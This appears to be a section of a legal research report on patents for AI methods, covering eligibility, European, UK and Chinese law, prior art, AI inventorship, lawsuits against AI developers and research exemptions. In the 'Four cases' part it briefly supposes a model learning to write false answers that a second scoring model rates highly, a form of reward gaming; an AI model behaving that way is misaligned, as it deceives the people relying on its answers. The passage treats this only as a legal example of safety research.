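### Three invented claims

The first claim uses standard machine learning on a new kind of data:

> A. A method of detecting deceptive answers, comprising: (a) collecting at least 10,000 answers from language models, each with a label of honest or deceptive; (b) training a neural network on the answers and labels; and (c) using the trained network to estimate the probability that a new answer is deceptive.

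This claim is like the dental claim, except that the network analyzes answers instead of teeth. The large number in (a) makes it sound specific, but so did the thousand images in Dental Monitoring's claim. The network is generic, and the claim does not specify how to make it better at finding deception. A court would almost certainly hold it ineligible, even if nobody had used a neural network for this purpose before.

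The second claim describes a change to the training procedure. Further training can make a model lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the change addresses this safety problem by adapting the idea behind elastic weight consolidation.

> B. A method of training a language model on a new task, comprising: (a) calculating how strongly the model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on each parameter; (b) training the model on the new task with a penalty for changing each parameter, the penalty increasing with the value from step (a); and (c) whenever the model's refusal rate on a test set falls below a threshold, restoring its last saved parameters and doubling the penalties.

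The Office would probably find claim B eligible under *Desjardins*. The claim should also have a fair chance in court, since it sets out how the model keeps its refusals and requires the steps that produce the benefit. A court would probably reject a claim to "training the model on a new task while preserving its refusals", because it would cover every way of reaching that result. The remaining danger for the owner is obviousness. Elastic weight consolidation has been public since 2017, so the patent's validity might depend on step (c), but restoring a saved model when a test goes badly is common practice.

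The third claim is the invented claim about human ratings from the start of the report, in which a second model scores a language model's answers and step (c) makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Its owner could argue that this changes how the model learns, as in *Desjardins*. A challenger could reply that much of machine learning consists of generating, scoring and adjusting, that step (c) only names a result, and that answers people like better are an improvement in content rather than in technology. I think a court could rule for either side.

 

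Earlier publications would defeat the claim anyway if somebody applied for it today. In 2019, OpenAI researchers published a method in which people chose among several answers from a language model, a second model learned from their choices, and its scores guided the first model's training. Any remaining difference, such as scoring two answers to the same prompt together, would probably be obvious.

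| Invented claim | Eligible at the Patent Office? | Eligible at the Federal Circuit? | New and not obvious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network that detects deceptive answers | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | Doubtful |
| Training with penalties that protect refusals | Probably | Probably, but untested | Depends on step (c) |
| Training on human ratings | Probably | Uncertain | No, if filed today |

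### What this leaves for safety work

Patents that merely apply machine learning to a subject tend to be held invalid, while patents on improved methods may be upheld. Sterne Kessler, a patent law firm, makes a similar distinction and says applicants should describe, for example, a new training process or a new way of preparing data. The Hampton Creek patent that EFF criticised, on using machine learning to analyse proteins, looks much weaker after *Recentive* than in 2017.

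This helps a safety project less than it helps most users of AI. If a hospital trains a standard network on its own scans, *Recentive* prevents anyone from monopolising that use merely by naming the field. Some safety work is similar, such as training an ordinary classifier to spot requests for help with weapons. But much of it aims to change how models learn or to find better ways of inspecting them, and an inventor who describes such a method precisely has a reasonable chance of a valid patent, though precise claims are easier to avoid.

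The same rulings weaken the plan to slow AI with patents. Courts now most readily strike down patents on applications, whose use outsiders can detect. That leaves mainly patents on training methods, which a laboratory can use in secret.

Doubts about validity would shrink a patent thicket but not eliminate it. Suppose that 40 of 50 relevant patents cover mere applications of machine learning and each have a 10% chance of surviving in court, while the other ten cover improved methods and each have a 50% chance. On average, nine would survive (4 + 5), but the project would not know which ones until courts had ruled.

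### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

An invention that cannot be patented in the United States may be patentable elsewhere. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs, but only "as such", and the European Patent Office (EPO) treats any claim that involves hardware as outside the exclusion. The invention must then pass the harder test of not being obvious, for which the EPO counts only features that help solve a technical problem.

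This nearly reverses the American pattern. The EPO's guidelines accept a neural network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor, because that purpose is technical, so a patent on applying machine learning to medical images may do better in Europe than Dental Monitoring's did in the United States. A patent on a general improvement to a model may do worse. In 2022 an EPO appeal board refused a claim on a neural network with fewer connections because the claim tied the network to no technical purpose. The board also did not accept that saving computation and storage was enough by itself. Claim B might therefore have more trouble in Europe than in the United States, unless its owner could show that protecting refusals solves a technical problem.

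The UK used a stricter test of its own until February 2026, when its Supreme Court decided *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents*. The company had trained a neural network to recommend music by using properties such as tempo to identify tracks that people would describe in similar terms. The Court held that a neural network is a computer program, but that the claims were not for a program "as such", because they involved hardware. It dropped the old test, adopted the EPO's general approach, and sent the application back to the UK patent office to decide the remaining questions. The ruling makes the exclusion for computer programs much easier to overcome, but the company's application could still fail for obviousness.

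China refuses claims on a bare algorithm but accepts those that use technical means to solve a technical problem. Since January 2024 its guidelines have also allowed claims on an AI algorithm that improves a computer's internal performance, if the claim ties the algorithm to the way the computer works. Examiners can also refuse a patent on ethical grounds, though this does not stop anyone from building the system. Guidelines in force since January 2026 give the example of a self-driving car that uses pedestrians' age and sex to choose whom to protect in an emergency, which they treat as contrary to public morality.

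### Prior art and challenges to granted patents

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier publication or public use contains every element. A claim is obvious if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have thought of it, for instance by predictably combining known methods. Machine-learning researchers publish many papers quickly, so an examiner or a defendant often has plenty of earlier papers to cite against a claim.

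US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after they publish their invention, so Hinton's group could still file on dropout after posting its paper. The European Patent Office has no general grace period, so the same paper would count against a European application filed after it.

A patent stays in force even after someone finds a paper that could invalidate it. In court, a granted patent is presumed valid, and a challenger must prove the facts against it by clear and convincing evidence. An eligibility defence can be quicker, because a judge may be able to decide it from the patent alone. Fox won dismissal in September 2023, ten months after Recentive sued, although the appeal took until April 2025.

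In 2011 Congress created a cheaper way to challenge a granted patent, called inter partes review, in which a board at the Patent Office reconsiders the patent. The challenger needs to show only that invalidity is more likely than not, but can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, so it cannot challenge eligibility. The board found several of Columbia's claims obvious in such a review before the jury trial. It also found all 15 claims of one Dental Monitoring patent obvious, but the Federal Circuit set that decision aside, according to ip fray's *Dental AI patent still has teeth after Federal Circuit vacates decision*. Three of those claims were then held ineligible for patenting.

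This route has become much narrower because the Office now often refuses to open a review, whatever the merits of the challenge. In one case, it agreed with Intel that an examiner appeared to have overlooked an important earlier publication, but still refused a review and told Intel to request a re-examination instead. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit declined to overturn refusals against Intel and two other companies (Bloomberg Law, *Court Rejects Trio of Tech Challenges to Patent Office Powers*, 2026). One of these companies, Tessell, wanted to challenge patents that named its own founders and employees as inventors, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2026).

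Under another policy, the Office more often refuses to review patents that have been in force for more than six years, reasoning that their owners have "settled expectations". Google argued that Congress had set no such limit, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in October 2026 (The News International, *Supreme Court rejects Google challenge to patent office review policy*). Google's dropout patent, granted in 2016, is now old enough to benefit from the policy.

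Anyone can still request a re-examination, which costs less than a full review, but the requester has almost no part in the process after that. Few open projects could have paid for a full review, but they benefited when a large company used one to cancel a weak patent, because a cancelled claim can't be enforced against anyone. With fewer reviews, more weak patents will stay in force.

### Inventions made by AI

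A US patent also needs a human inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing beacon. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", meaning a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023.

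Thaler insisted that no person had invented anything. Most applicants will name a person as inventor, so the practical question is how much that person must have done. The Patent Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the traditional test of conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

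Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find a training method that makes models less deceptive. The agent runs 500 experiments and returns a method that works. The researcher had a goal but no idea of the method, so it is hard to see how they conceived it. If the researcher had specified the method and the agent had only tested it, the researcher would be the inventor. Many real projects will fall between these cases, with people and AI systems refining each other's suggestions for weeks.

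The Office normally accepts the names on an application, so a wrongly named inventor may be discovered only in a lawsuit, when the defendant can demand records of who or what proposed each step. As AI does more of the research, defendants should be able to use this defence against more patents. Obviousness may also become a stronger defence. If ordinary engineers have agents that would find the same method in an afternoon, a court might conclude that it was obvious, though US courts have not settled how such tools change the level of ordinary skill.

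A method without a human inventor is free for anyone to use once it is public, though a company that cannot patent it has less reason to publish it.

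## How many AI patents there are and who gets sued

Courts test only a small fraction of AI patents. WIPO counted over 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025 (a family is the set of applications for one invention in different countries). Of these, 37,808 concerned generative AI, twice as many as a year earlier. Cohen found only 53 US lawsuits filed in 2025 over patents in the neural-network class. An open project needs to know how many of the patents could affect it and which developers the owners sue.

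### The newest counts

WIPO's total includes applications that patent offices have not granted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of AI patents granted worldwide at 131,121 in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1%, or about 15,900.

Most of these patents have no force against a laboratory in the United States. Chinese applicants mostly file at home, and only about 9% of the generative-AI families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions, according to WIPO. That share may rise, since applicants often file abroad later. American patents may have influence out of proportion to their number. They received just over half of the citations from later patents to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, though researchers dispute how well citations measure impact.

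SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is now the largest owner of generative-AI patents, with 2,985 patent families, nearly all filed in 2023. Tencent, Ping An and Baidu come next in WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*. The leading American owners are Google's parent company (1,083 families), Microsoft (865) and IBM (821).

Apart from Google, the laboratories with the strongest models patent very little. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed 27 US applications on AI in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, compared with 671 from Google and 682 from Samsung. xAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had no AI patents. OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features such as text editing and image generation, rather than basic model designs. But US applications on AI agents rose 40% in 2025, so more patents on agents are likely.

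### What counts as an AI patent

IFI CLAIMS counted 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years by its own measure. Stanford HAI counted more for 2024. The totals probably differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI patent. For example, only one count might include a patent on a camera that uses a neural network to help it focus.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, applied four definitions to the same US patents, granted between 1990 and 2019:

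| Definition of an AI patent | Patents found |
|---|---|
| The text contains certain AI keywords | 67,187 |
| It matches WIPO's mix of technical classes and keywords | 158,652 |
| It has citation links to AI research | 178,004 |
| The US Patent Office's machine-learning model selects it | 595,047 |

Across four definitions of an AI patent, the largest total is almost nine times the smallest. Of the 735,565 patents that met at least one definition, only 1.36%, or about 10,000, met all four.

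The Patent Office's model also makes many mistakes. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model finds only 37.5% of true AI patents, and that only 40.5% of the patents it selects are about AI. If there were 1,000 true AI patents, the model would select about 926 patents, which is close to the correct total, but about 551 of them would not be about AI.

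Fang and colleagues trained a better model and used it to identify 876,668 US AI patents granted between 1976 and 2023. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the work, gives 48,197 for 2023 alone, three times Stanford HAI's figure for the following year. On test examples that people had labelled, 97% of the model's selections were correct. It may do worse on patents that people disagree about.

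### Why a count does not measure a thicket

A thicket exists only in relation to a particular project. Measuring one would require counting the separate owners who hold at least one patent that is in force where the project operates, would survive in court, and covers something the project does and cannot easily change. The counts above don't take any of these conditions into account.

A more accurate count of AI patents would hardly help in estimating how many an open project infringes, because nobody knows what share of them cover something the project does. Suppose that 200,000 are in force in the United States. The project would infringe 200 of them if the share is one in 1,000, but only two if it is one in 100,000.

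The number of owners matters too, since one owner with 800 patents can license them all in a single agreement. Fang and colleagues found that a few large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominate US patenting in almost every branch of AI. A builder may have fewer owners to deal with than the number of patents suggests, and IBM and Microsoft have also joined the patent-sharing group SAIL. But the plaintiffs suing AI laboratories are mostly small owners, whose patents make up very little of the total, rather than these large companies.

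A count also gives every patent the same weight. Google's dropout patent has a short claim on a technique that thousands of people have used. A patent from the University of Tennessee has a claim so long and specific that few people would expect a language model to infringe it, but its owner has sued Anthropic over it.

### The Tennessee suit against Anthropic

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for patent infringement in Delaware in July 2026. The foundation is a non-profit that licenses the university's patents and is not part of the university, according to Brittain's corrected report for Reuters. It wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement. The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents* says the suit targets Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and traces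 the technology to a university laboratory with seven issued patents.

Birdwell, Dean and Schuman (2018) describe one of the two inventions in *Method and apparatus for constructing, using and reusing components and structures*. They filed the application in October 2014, so the patent should last until October 2034 if the foundation pays the fees. The patent concerns neuromorphic networks, which imitate nerve cells more closely than ordinary neural networks do. An artificial neuron collects charge, fires when the charge passes a threshold, and then rests for a refractory period. A synapse carries the signal to another neuron after a delay. A few connected neurons can form a central pattern generator, which repeats a rhythm as the nerve cells that control walking do.

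Claim 10 covers a method of building such a generator and using it to control an outside system when a component is about to fail. *From Neuromorphic Hardware to Claude Code*, a post on the blog of p4sc4l, sets out how the foundation applies the claim to Claude Code. ChatGPT wrote the post from the complaint, so its details are less reliable than the complaint itself. It gives these matches:

| Claim 10 requires | Alleged counterpart in Claude Code |
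|---|---|
| A central pattern generator with cyclic or regenerative behaviour | A background scheduler and a process that condenses the agent's memories |
| Input and output neurons at the edge of a two-dimensional array | Items at the edge of the grid that arranges the terminal display |
| A synapse that connects neurons | References and messages between software components |
| A programmable threshold | The conditions that trigger the condensing of memories |
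| A programmable refractory period | Lock-out periods |
| A programmable delay or distance | Retry intervals and time limits on tools |
| Prediction of a component failure | Overflow of the model's context, full memory, command errors and crashes |
| A control signal to an actuator | Shell commands, key presses and mouse clicks |

Claim 10 also requires the synapse to let at least two signals travel through it together, and the post gives no counterpart for this.

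Some of the matches are plausible on their own, but they come from unrelated parts of the product. The grid arranges text on a screen, and the scheduler starts tasks in the background. The claim requires the neurons and synapses to belong to one network and describes them as "circuit elements". A judge who decided that this phrase means hardware would probably end this part of the case.

The all-elements rule makes such a long claim hard to enforce. If the foundation had a 70% chance of winning on each of the eight elements in the table, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of winning on all eight would be 0.7^8, or about 6%. But the outcomes are linked, because a ruling on "circuit element" would affect several at once.

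The other patent, number 10,095,718, may be easier to apply to software. Its claim 35 covers an array of circuit elements that can each act as a neuron or a synapse. According to p4sc4l's post, the foundation treats Claude's weights as circuit elements, its agents as neurons and the messages between them as synapses. To support this, the foundation cites Anthropic's interpretability research, a major branch of AI safety that tries to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic's staff described features inside a model as neurons and groups of them as circuits.

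Even if the suit fails, this tactic may lead a company's lawyers to ask its safety researchers to publish less. Published safety research can give a patent owner evidence against a company that keeps its code private.

*Anthropic Seeks To Dodge AI Patent Suit From U. of Tenn* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked the court to end the suit, arguing that the patents do not cover Claude. This argument is separate from whether the inventions are eligible for patents.

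The foundation had never enforced these patents before, although many later patents cite them. Ritti (2026) suggests in *US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* that other universities' licensing offices may now re-examine their own patents.

### Other suits against AI developers

A 2023 lawsuit is closer to the situation of an open project. FriendliAI, a company unrelated to Friendly AI research, sued Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes much of its own software. FriendliAI sells software for running generative models and had patented a way for a server to handle many requests at once.

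A simple server processes requests in groups and waits for the longest answer in each group to finish before it starts the next group. If four answers need 10, 20, 30 and 100 steps, the server reserves 4 × 100 = 400 steps but uses only 160, so 60% are wasted. With FriendliAI's method, a new request can replace a finished one after any step.

FriendliAI alleged that Hugging Face used this method in Text Generation Inference, a program whose code anyone could download. If the patent claim was valid and covered the program, people who ran it in the United States would have infringed too. A month earlier, researchers at Berkeley had released vLLM, a free program that also replaces finished requests in this way, but FriendliAI did not name them in the suit. It is unclear how the case ended.

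*Neural AI v. NVIDIA* concerns the chips most developers use to train their models. Neural AI was formed in Texas in July 2024, received its patents from the software company Neurala, and sued two months later. The patents cover moving intermediate results from a graphics processor to a computer's main processor, correcting them there, and feeding them into the next step. According to Mondaq, the suit targets seven of NVIDIA's chip designs. If NVIDIA had to pay a royalty on every chip, it might pass the cost on to AI developers who had never heard of the patents.

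On 12 November 2026, Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies separately sued Anthropic and OpenAI over five patents. Its inventors, Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, applied for patents on machine learning in 2015 and 2016, before Google applied for its transformer patent. According to Reuters, Flinn says both companies built their businesses on reasoning, search, memory, coding and other abilities that the patents cover. Weld describes the patents as covering attention, which nearly every language model uses. But researchers published an attention method for translation in September 2014, so Flinn may have to show that its claims cover something newer.

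Several more suits concern particular products. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026) describes a Texas suit by Many Worlds 2T Innovations and calls a challenge from OpenAI to the patents' eligibility "virtually guaranteed". Semantic Engines, a text analytics company, sued over Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Copilot Targeted in Inventor’s AI Search Patent Suit* (2026). Ex Parte's *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC* describes a suit over OpenAI's video program Sora that relies on patents for animated electronic messages. In May 2026, one patent owner sued five makers of transcription and customer-service software, according to Weld (2026).

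Reuters described the Tennessee case as probably the first patent suit against Anthropic, but GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*, a page of court records, lists Anthropic as a party to a Delaware patent suit from October 2025. Haden Christian Yonce, apparently an individual inventor, filed the Delaware suit against six AI companies.

In the table, a dash means that the remedy or technology is unconfirmed.

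| Plaintiff | Defendant | Technology | Remedy sought | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FriendliAI | Hugging Face | Serving many requests to a language model | – | Filed July 2023; outcome unclear |
| Neural AI | NVIDIA | Running neural networks on graphics processors | – | Filed September 2024 |
| Haden Christian Yonce | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | – | – | Filed October 2025 |
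| MITII | OpenAI | Animated messages (Sora) | – | Filed November 2025; before a second California court since January 2026 |
| Semantic Engines | Microsoft | Searching several documents (Copilot) | – | Filed April 2026 |
| One patent owner | Five speech and customer-service companies | Neural networks | – | Filed by May 2026 |
| University of Tennessee Research Foundation | Anthropic | Neuromorphic networks (Claude Code) | Damages and injunction | Anthropic sought dismissal in October 2026 |
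| Many Worlds 2T Innovations | OpenAI | Search, recommendation and content generation | Royalties and increased damages | Filed August 2026 |
| Flinn AI Technologies | Anthropic; OpenAI | Attention and other neural-network methods | Damages | Filed November 2026 |

### Why owners choose these defendants

Nearly all the defendants sell widely used products, so a royalty on their sales could be large. Most also publish manuals or technical papers, which help a patent owner write a detailed complaint before seeing any private code.

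A large patent portfolio would not have protected the defendants from every plaintiff. The Tennessee foundation, for example, has no AI product that Anthropic could countersue over. Plaintiffs have also sued Microsoft and Google despite their thousands of patents.

Many of the patents are older than the products. The patent families asserted against NVIDIA and Microsoft date from 2006 and 2007, and Tennessee's inventors first filed in 2013. Some suits were filed in the years Eckersley predicted, but most of them concern older ideas. These patents are harder to find because a search for "language model" would miss a claim about synapses.

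Columbia and Rensselaer, like Tennessee's foundation, have sued over their patents. An open project should therefore not expect universities to be lenient merely because they exist to spread knowledge. All three sued large companies, though, and would gain little from suing a project without revenue.

### Whether anyone has sued a non-profit AI project

None of these suits names an academic, non-profit or volunteer AI project. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but the plaintiffs sued its commercial companies. The absence of suits against small projects is weak evidence that they are safe, because the cases come from news reports and court records about well-known companies rather than from a systematic search for small defendants.

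Such a search would be laborious. US court records show which cases are patent cases, but not which ones involve AI or have a charity as the defendant. GreyB's page on the Yonce suit lists no patents, even though six of the best-known AI companies are parties. A researcher could look up the defendants in the 53 suits that Cohen counted, but would miss suits over patents in other classes, which may include MITII's patents on animated messages.

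Outside AI, at least one patent owner has sued a non-profit software project. In 2019 Rothschild Patent Imaging, a patent assertion entity, sued the GNOME Foundation, which supports a free desktop for Linux, over a photo manager called Shotwell. GNOME refused to settle on Rothschild's terms, raised money from donors and found lawyers who worked for free. Rothschild dropped the case in 2020 and agreed not to enforce its patents against open-source software.

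Rothschild sued GNOME although it could expect little money, so a group cannot rely on being poor to avoid a lawsuit. The suit did not stop GNOME's work, but GNOME was well known and had thousands of supporters to call on. An obscure AI group might have withdrawn its software when the complaint arrived.

A laboratory at a state university has some extra protection because the US Constitution generally shields states from patent suits for damages in federal court. Private universities and outsiders who use a state university's code do not have this protection.

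The average risk to an open project seems very low. Stanford HAI reports 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Even if each of Cohen's 53 suits had targeted a different one of these projects, a given project's chance of being sued in 2025 would have been about one in 100,000. But most of these projects are too small for any patent owner to notice. If companies built a project's safety methods into widely used products, the project and those companies would look much more like the defendants in the table.

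### Letters and settlements

Lawsuits are only the public part of enforcement. A patent owner often begins with a letter, and the recipient may pay, remove a feature or ignore the letter. If the two sides settle, they usually keep the terms secret.

Some complaints show that the private stage before a lawsuit can last for years. According to Neural AI, the inventors first discussed their technology with NVIDIA in 2007, and in 2016 NVIDIA opened talks about investing roughly $10 million in their company. Outsiders had little chance of learning of the dispute before the 2024 suit. Semantic Engines' founder contacted Microsoft in 2007, 19 years before suing it. In the Tennessee case, it is unclear from the complaint whether the two sides ever discussed a licence, according to The Next Web.

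The number of suits therefore gives little idea of the number of threats. The 53 suits of 2025 imply 265 letters if owners send five for every suit, and 2,650 if they send 50. No public register shows the true ratio.

Open projects would find it harder than companies to keep a patent owner's demand secret, because volunteers have to discuss how to respond and anyone can see when they remove a feature from the code. So the lack of well-known complaints from open AI projects is some evidence that patent owners rarely threaten them directly. It is much weaker evidence that patents don't deter companies from using the projects' work, because a company that rejects an open safety tool on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it.

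## Whether research is exempt from patent infringement

Doing research can be a complete defence to a patent infringement claim in much of Europe and in Japan, depending on what the research is about. In the United States it almost never is, even for a university.

### How the US exemption shrank

No US statute contains a general research exemption. Judges created the existing one, beginning with *Whittemore v. Cutter* in 1813. Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could never have intended to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments" or to find out whether it worked as described. FindLaw's *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exception To Patent Infringement* points out that "philosophical" then meant "scientific". Read that way, Story's exemption covered ordinary science, provided the scientist did not plan to use the machine for profit.

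Later courts looked more closely at what the experimenter stood to gain. USPTO's *Experimental Use Exception Request for Comments* (2024), which asks the public whether Congress should change the law, traces this development. In 1896 a court held that experimenting on a patented cigarette machine to show that a competing product was better did not count as experimental use. In *Roche v. Bolar* (1984), the drug company Bolar had begun testing a generic copy of Roche's patented drug to get approval to sell the copy. The Federal Circuit held that this infringed because Bolar was experimenting for business reasons and not out of curiosity or for "strictly philosophical inquiry", a phrase that uses Story's word "philosophical" but apparently not in his sense.

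The leading case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a professor, moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989. He personally owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the next year. Duke kept using the lasers, and Madey sued. The trial judge found for Duke, largely because it was a non-profit university dedicated to teaching and research.

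The Federal Circuit reversed. It held that the exemption covers only acts done "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". An act that furthers the user's "legitimate business" is not exempt, even if that business is not commercial. A university's business is research and teaching, and even a project with no commercial application furthers that business by educating the students and staff who take part, raising the university's status and helping it attract grants. The court added that Duke earned a good deal from licensing its own patents.

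A non-profit AI safety laboratory's legitimate business is making AI safe. Under this reasoning, the better an experiment serves that purpose, the weaker the laboratory's claim to the exemption. Someone who tries a patented training method at home for fun has a better defence than the laboratory does.

In the paper *Madey v. Duke University*, Cai writes that *Madey* was the first case in which the Federal Circuit considered whether to treat a non-profit research institution differently from a company. Cai concludes that the court practically eliminated the defence for academic research. The defendant also has to prove that the exemption applies. The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003, and the Patent Office still described *Madey* as the current law in 2024.

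A future court might limit *Madey* to its facts, because Duke was using the lasers as laboratory equipment. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders 2003) describes the older doctrine as protecting people who tested whether a device worked as claimed or re-created a process to observe its effects. *Madey* does not expressly reject an exemption for those uses, but its "legitimate business" rule, as worded, would exclude most of them.

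### The exemption for drug approval

Congress reacted to *Roche v. Bolar* within the year by enacting section 271(e)(1) of Title 35, which lets people use a patented invention in ways reasonably related to preparing information for federal drug regulators. The exemption also covers medical devices. A company can therefore finish testing a generic drug while the patent is in force and be ready to sell it when the patent expires.

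Section 271(e)(1) does not cover an AI laboratory's tests of a chatbot for deception, even if they resemble a clinical trial, because the laboratory is not preparing a submission to a drug regulator. The exemption might cover a company seeking approval for software that reads X-rays, but only for work related to that approval. If Congress required developers of general AI models to submit safety data to a new regulator, it would also have to amend section 271(e)(1) for the exemption to cover their tests.

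### Research on an invention and research with it

Most other large economies have written a research exemption into their statutes. Many distinguish between research on an invention and research with it. European law generally exempts an engineer who takes apart a patented microscope to see how it works, but not a biologist who uses the microscope to look at cells.

Germany, the United Kingdom and the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court all exempt acts done "for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter" of the invention. Their nearly identical wording comes from a 1975 European convention that never took effect, though several countries copied it into their own laws.

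German courts read "experimental purposes" broadly. WIPO's *Research Exception in Germany*, which reproduces Germany's own account of its law, defines an experiment as any planned action to gain knowledge. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice allowed clinical trials testing whether a patented drug could treat other diseases. In *Klinische Versuche II* (1997), it allowed trials meant to produce data for marketing approval and held that a commercial aim does not by itself defeat the exemption.

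The court also limited the exemption. It does not cover tests that only investigate commercial questions, such as what price customers will accept, or experiments on a larger scale than their purpose justifies. It also does not cover experiments meant only to disrupt sales of the patented product. German legal commentators take the view that it does not cover using the invention merely as a tool either.

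UK courts also allow an experimenter to have a long-term commercial aim, but they define "experiment" more narrowly. Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP* explains that in *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985), a dispute over a weedkiller, the Court of Appeal suggested that trials meant to show a customer or a regulator that a product works are not experiments. The UK has a separate exemption for acts "done privately and for purposes which are not commercial", quoted in Morgan Lewis' *An Expansion to the Experimental Use Exception to Patent Infringement* (2024).

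The Unified Patent Court (UPC) has heard patent cases for a group of EU countries since 2023. Article 27 of the *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* exempts private, non-commercial acts in paragraph (a) and experiments in paragraph (b). Paragraph (k) also exempts certain acts that EU copyright law allows lawful users of a computer program to perform, including studying how it works. This could help people who test AI software they have obtained legally, though it is unclear whether a file of trained weights counts as a program.

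No known UPC ruling applies Article 27(b) to AI. Santos (2025), in *Between labs and algorithms*, notes that the provision is open to every field of technology but seems to assume that people are doing the experiments in a laboratory. A court might have to decide whether an AI agent that runs thousands of variations overnight is experimenting. The German definition suggests that it is, if somebody planned the work to learn something.

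Japan's exemption has the simplest wording. Under Article 69(1) of its Patent Act, a patent does not prevent anyone from working the invention "for experimental or research purposes". Japanese courts have applied this to clinical trials of generic drugs (1999) and of brand-name drugs (2021). The text does not require the research to relate to the subject matter of the invention, so a researcher could argue that it also covers using the invention as a research tool. But Japanese commentators have generally read it more narrowly.

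The European exemptions are broader than the American one, as the Patent Office's notice says, but its explanation that they apply to "any experimental purpose" is misleading for anyone who needs a patented method as a tool.

### Four cases

In this example, the hypothetical three-step claim, on training a language model with scores from a second model, is valid and in force in the United States, Germany and the UK. No reported ruling in the US or Europe appears to apply a research exemption to training an AI model, so the answers in the table are predictions based on cases about lasers, drugs and weedkillers.

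| Case | United States | Germany, the UK and the UPC | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student reimplements the method to find out how it fails | Probably infringes, if the work is for a degree | Almost certainly exempt | Whether *Madey* covers testing the invention itself |
| A university uses the method as a tool to train a test model | Infringes | Probably infringes | How to treat a model used for both purposes |
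| A non-profit publishes the code and weights | Not exempt | Publication probably not exempt, even if the experiment was | Whether weights are a product of the patented method |
| A company runs internal safety tests | Infringes if the tests use the method | Exempt if the method is what the company is testing | Whether tests done for an AI regulator are experiments |

The student wants to know when the method teaches a model to write false answers that the second model rates highly. They train 20 small models with different settings and record which ones learn to do this. German law exempts the experiment because it is a planned attempt to learn about the patented method, and would still exempt it if the student hoped to found a company on the results. In the US, the student's use of the method is enough to infringe. Story's exemption for finding out whether a machine produces its described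 effects would fit the experiment, but a thesis also serves the university's business of educating students, so the student's lawyer would have to persuade a court that *Madey* does not apply to research on an invention. A hobbyist who ran the same experiment out of curiosity could rely on *Madey* itself.

In the second case, the university is developing a lie detector for AI and uses the patented method only to train an ordinary chatbot for testing it. The university is studying the detector and using the method as a tool, as the laser was used in *Madey*. European courts would probably not exempt this use either, although Belgium's national exemption expressly covers scientific research with an invention as well as research on it.

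Treating the university less generously than the student makes some sense. The university could probably use a chatbot trained another way, whereas nobody can find out how the patented method fails without using it. But the distinction is hard to apply to safety research, where the same model is often used both to study the method that trained it and to research something else. If the university kept the student's 20 models and tested its lie detector on them for the next two years, a German court would have to decide whether the exemption for making the models also covered the later use.

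The scale of an experiment could also matter under *Klinische Versuche II*. Some failures may appear only in very large models, so a researcher might have a good reason to train one that costs millions of dollars. The researcher should record that reason, because a court may ask whether a smaller model would have been enough.

The non-profit in the third case has run the student's experiment and now wants to share it. A paper that describes the method does not infringe the patent, because describing a method is not using it. Releasing code that performs all three steps is riskier, because in the US the non-profit could be liable for inducing its users to infringe if it knew of the patent. Under *Madey*, the research exemption would not protect it, since distributing safe methods is its business.

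In Europe, someone who supplies the means to carry out a patented invention can infringe even when the recipient is exempt, as Bird & Bird notes for private users. The same rule applies when the recipient is an experimenter. The patent owner must also show that users were meant to put the invention into effect. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal, March 27, 2026, Order, UPC_CoA_898/2025* (2026), an owner can establish this from objective circumstances. Instructions for running the training code would be an obvious example. It is less clear whether code published free of charge counts as "means".

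European patents on a process also cover products obtained directly by it. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that video data encoded by a patented process could be such a product. A trained model's weights are also data produced by a process, so a patent owner might persuade a court to extend the ruling to them. If so, a company that used downloaded weights in a product would infringe in Germany even if it never ran the patented training method.

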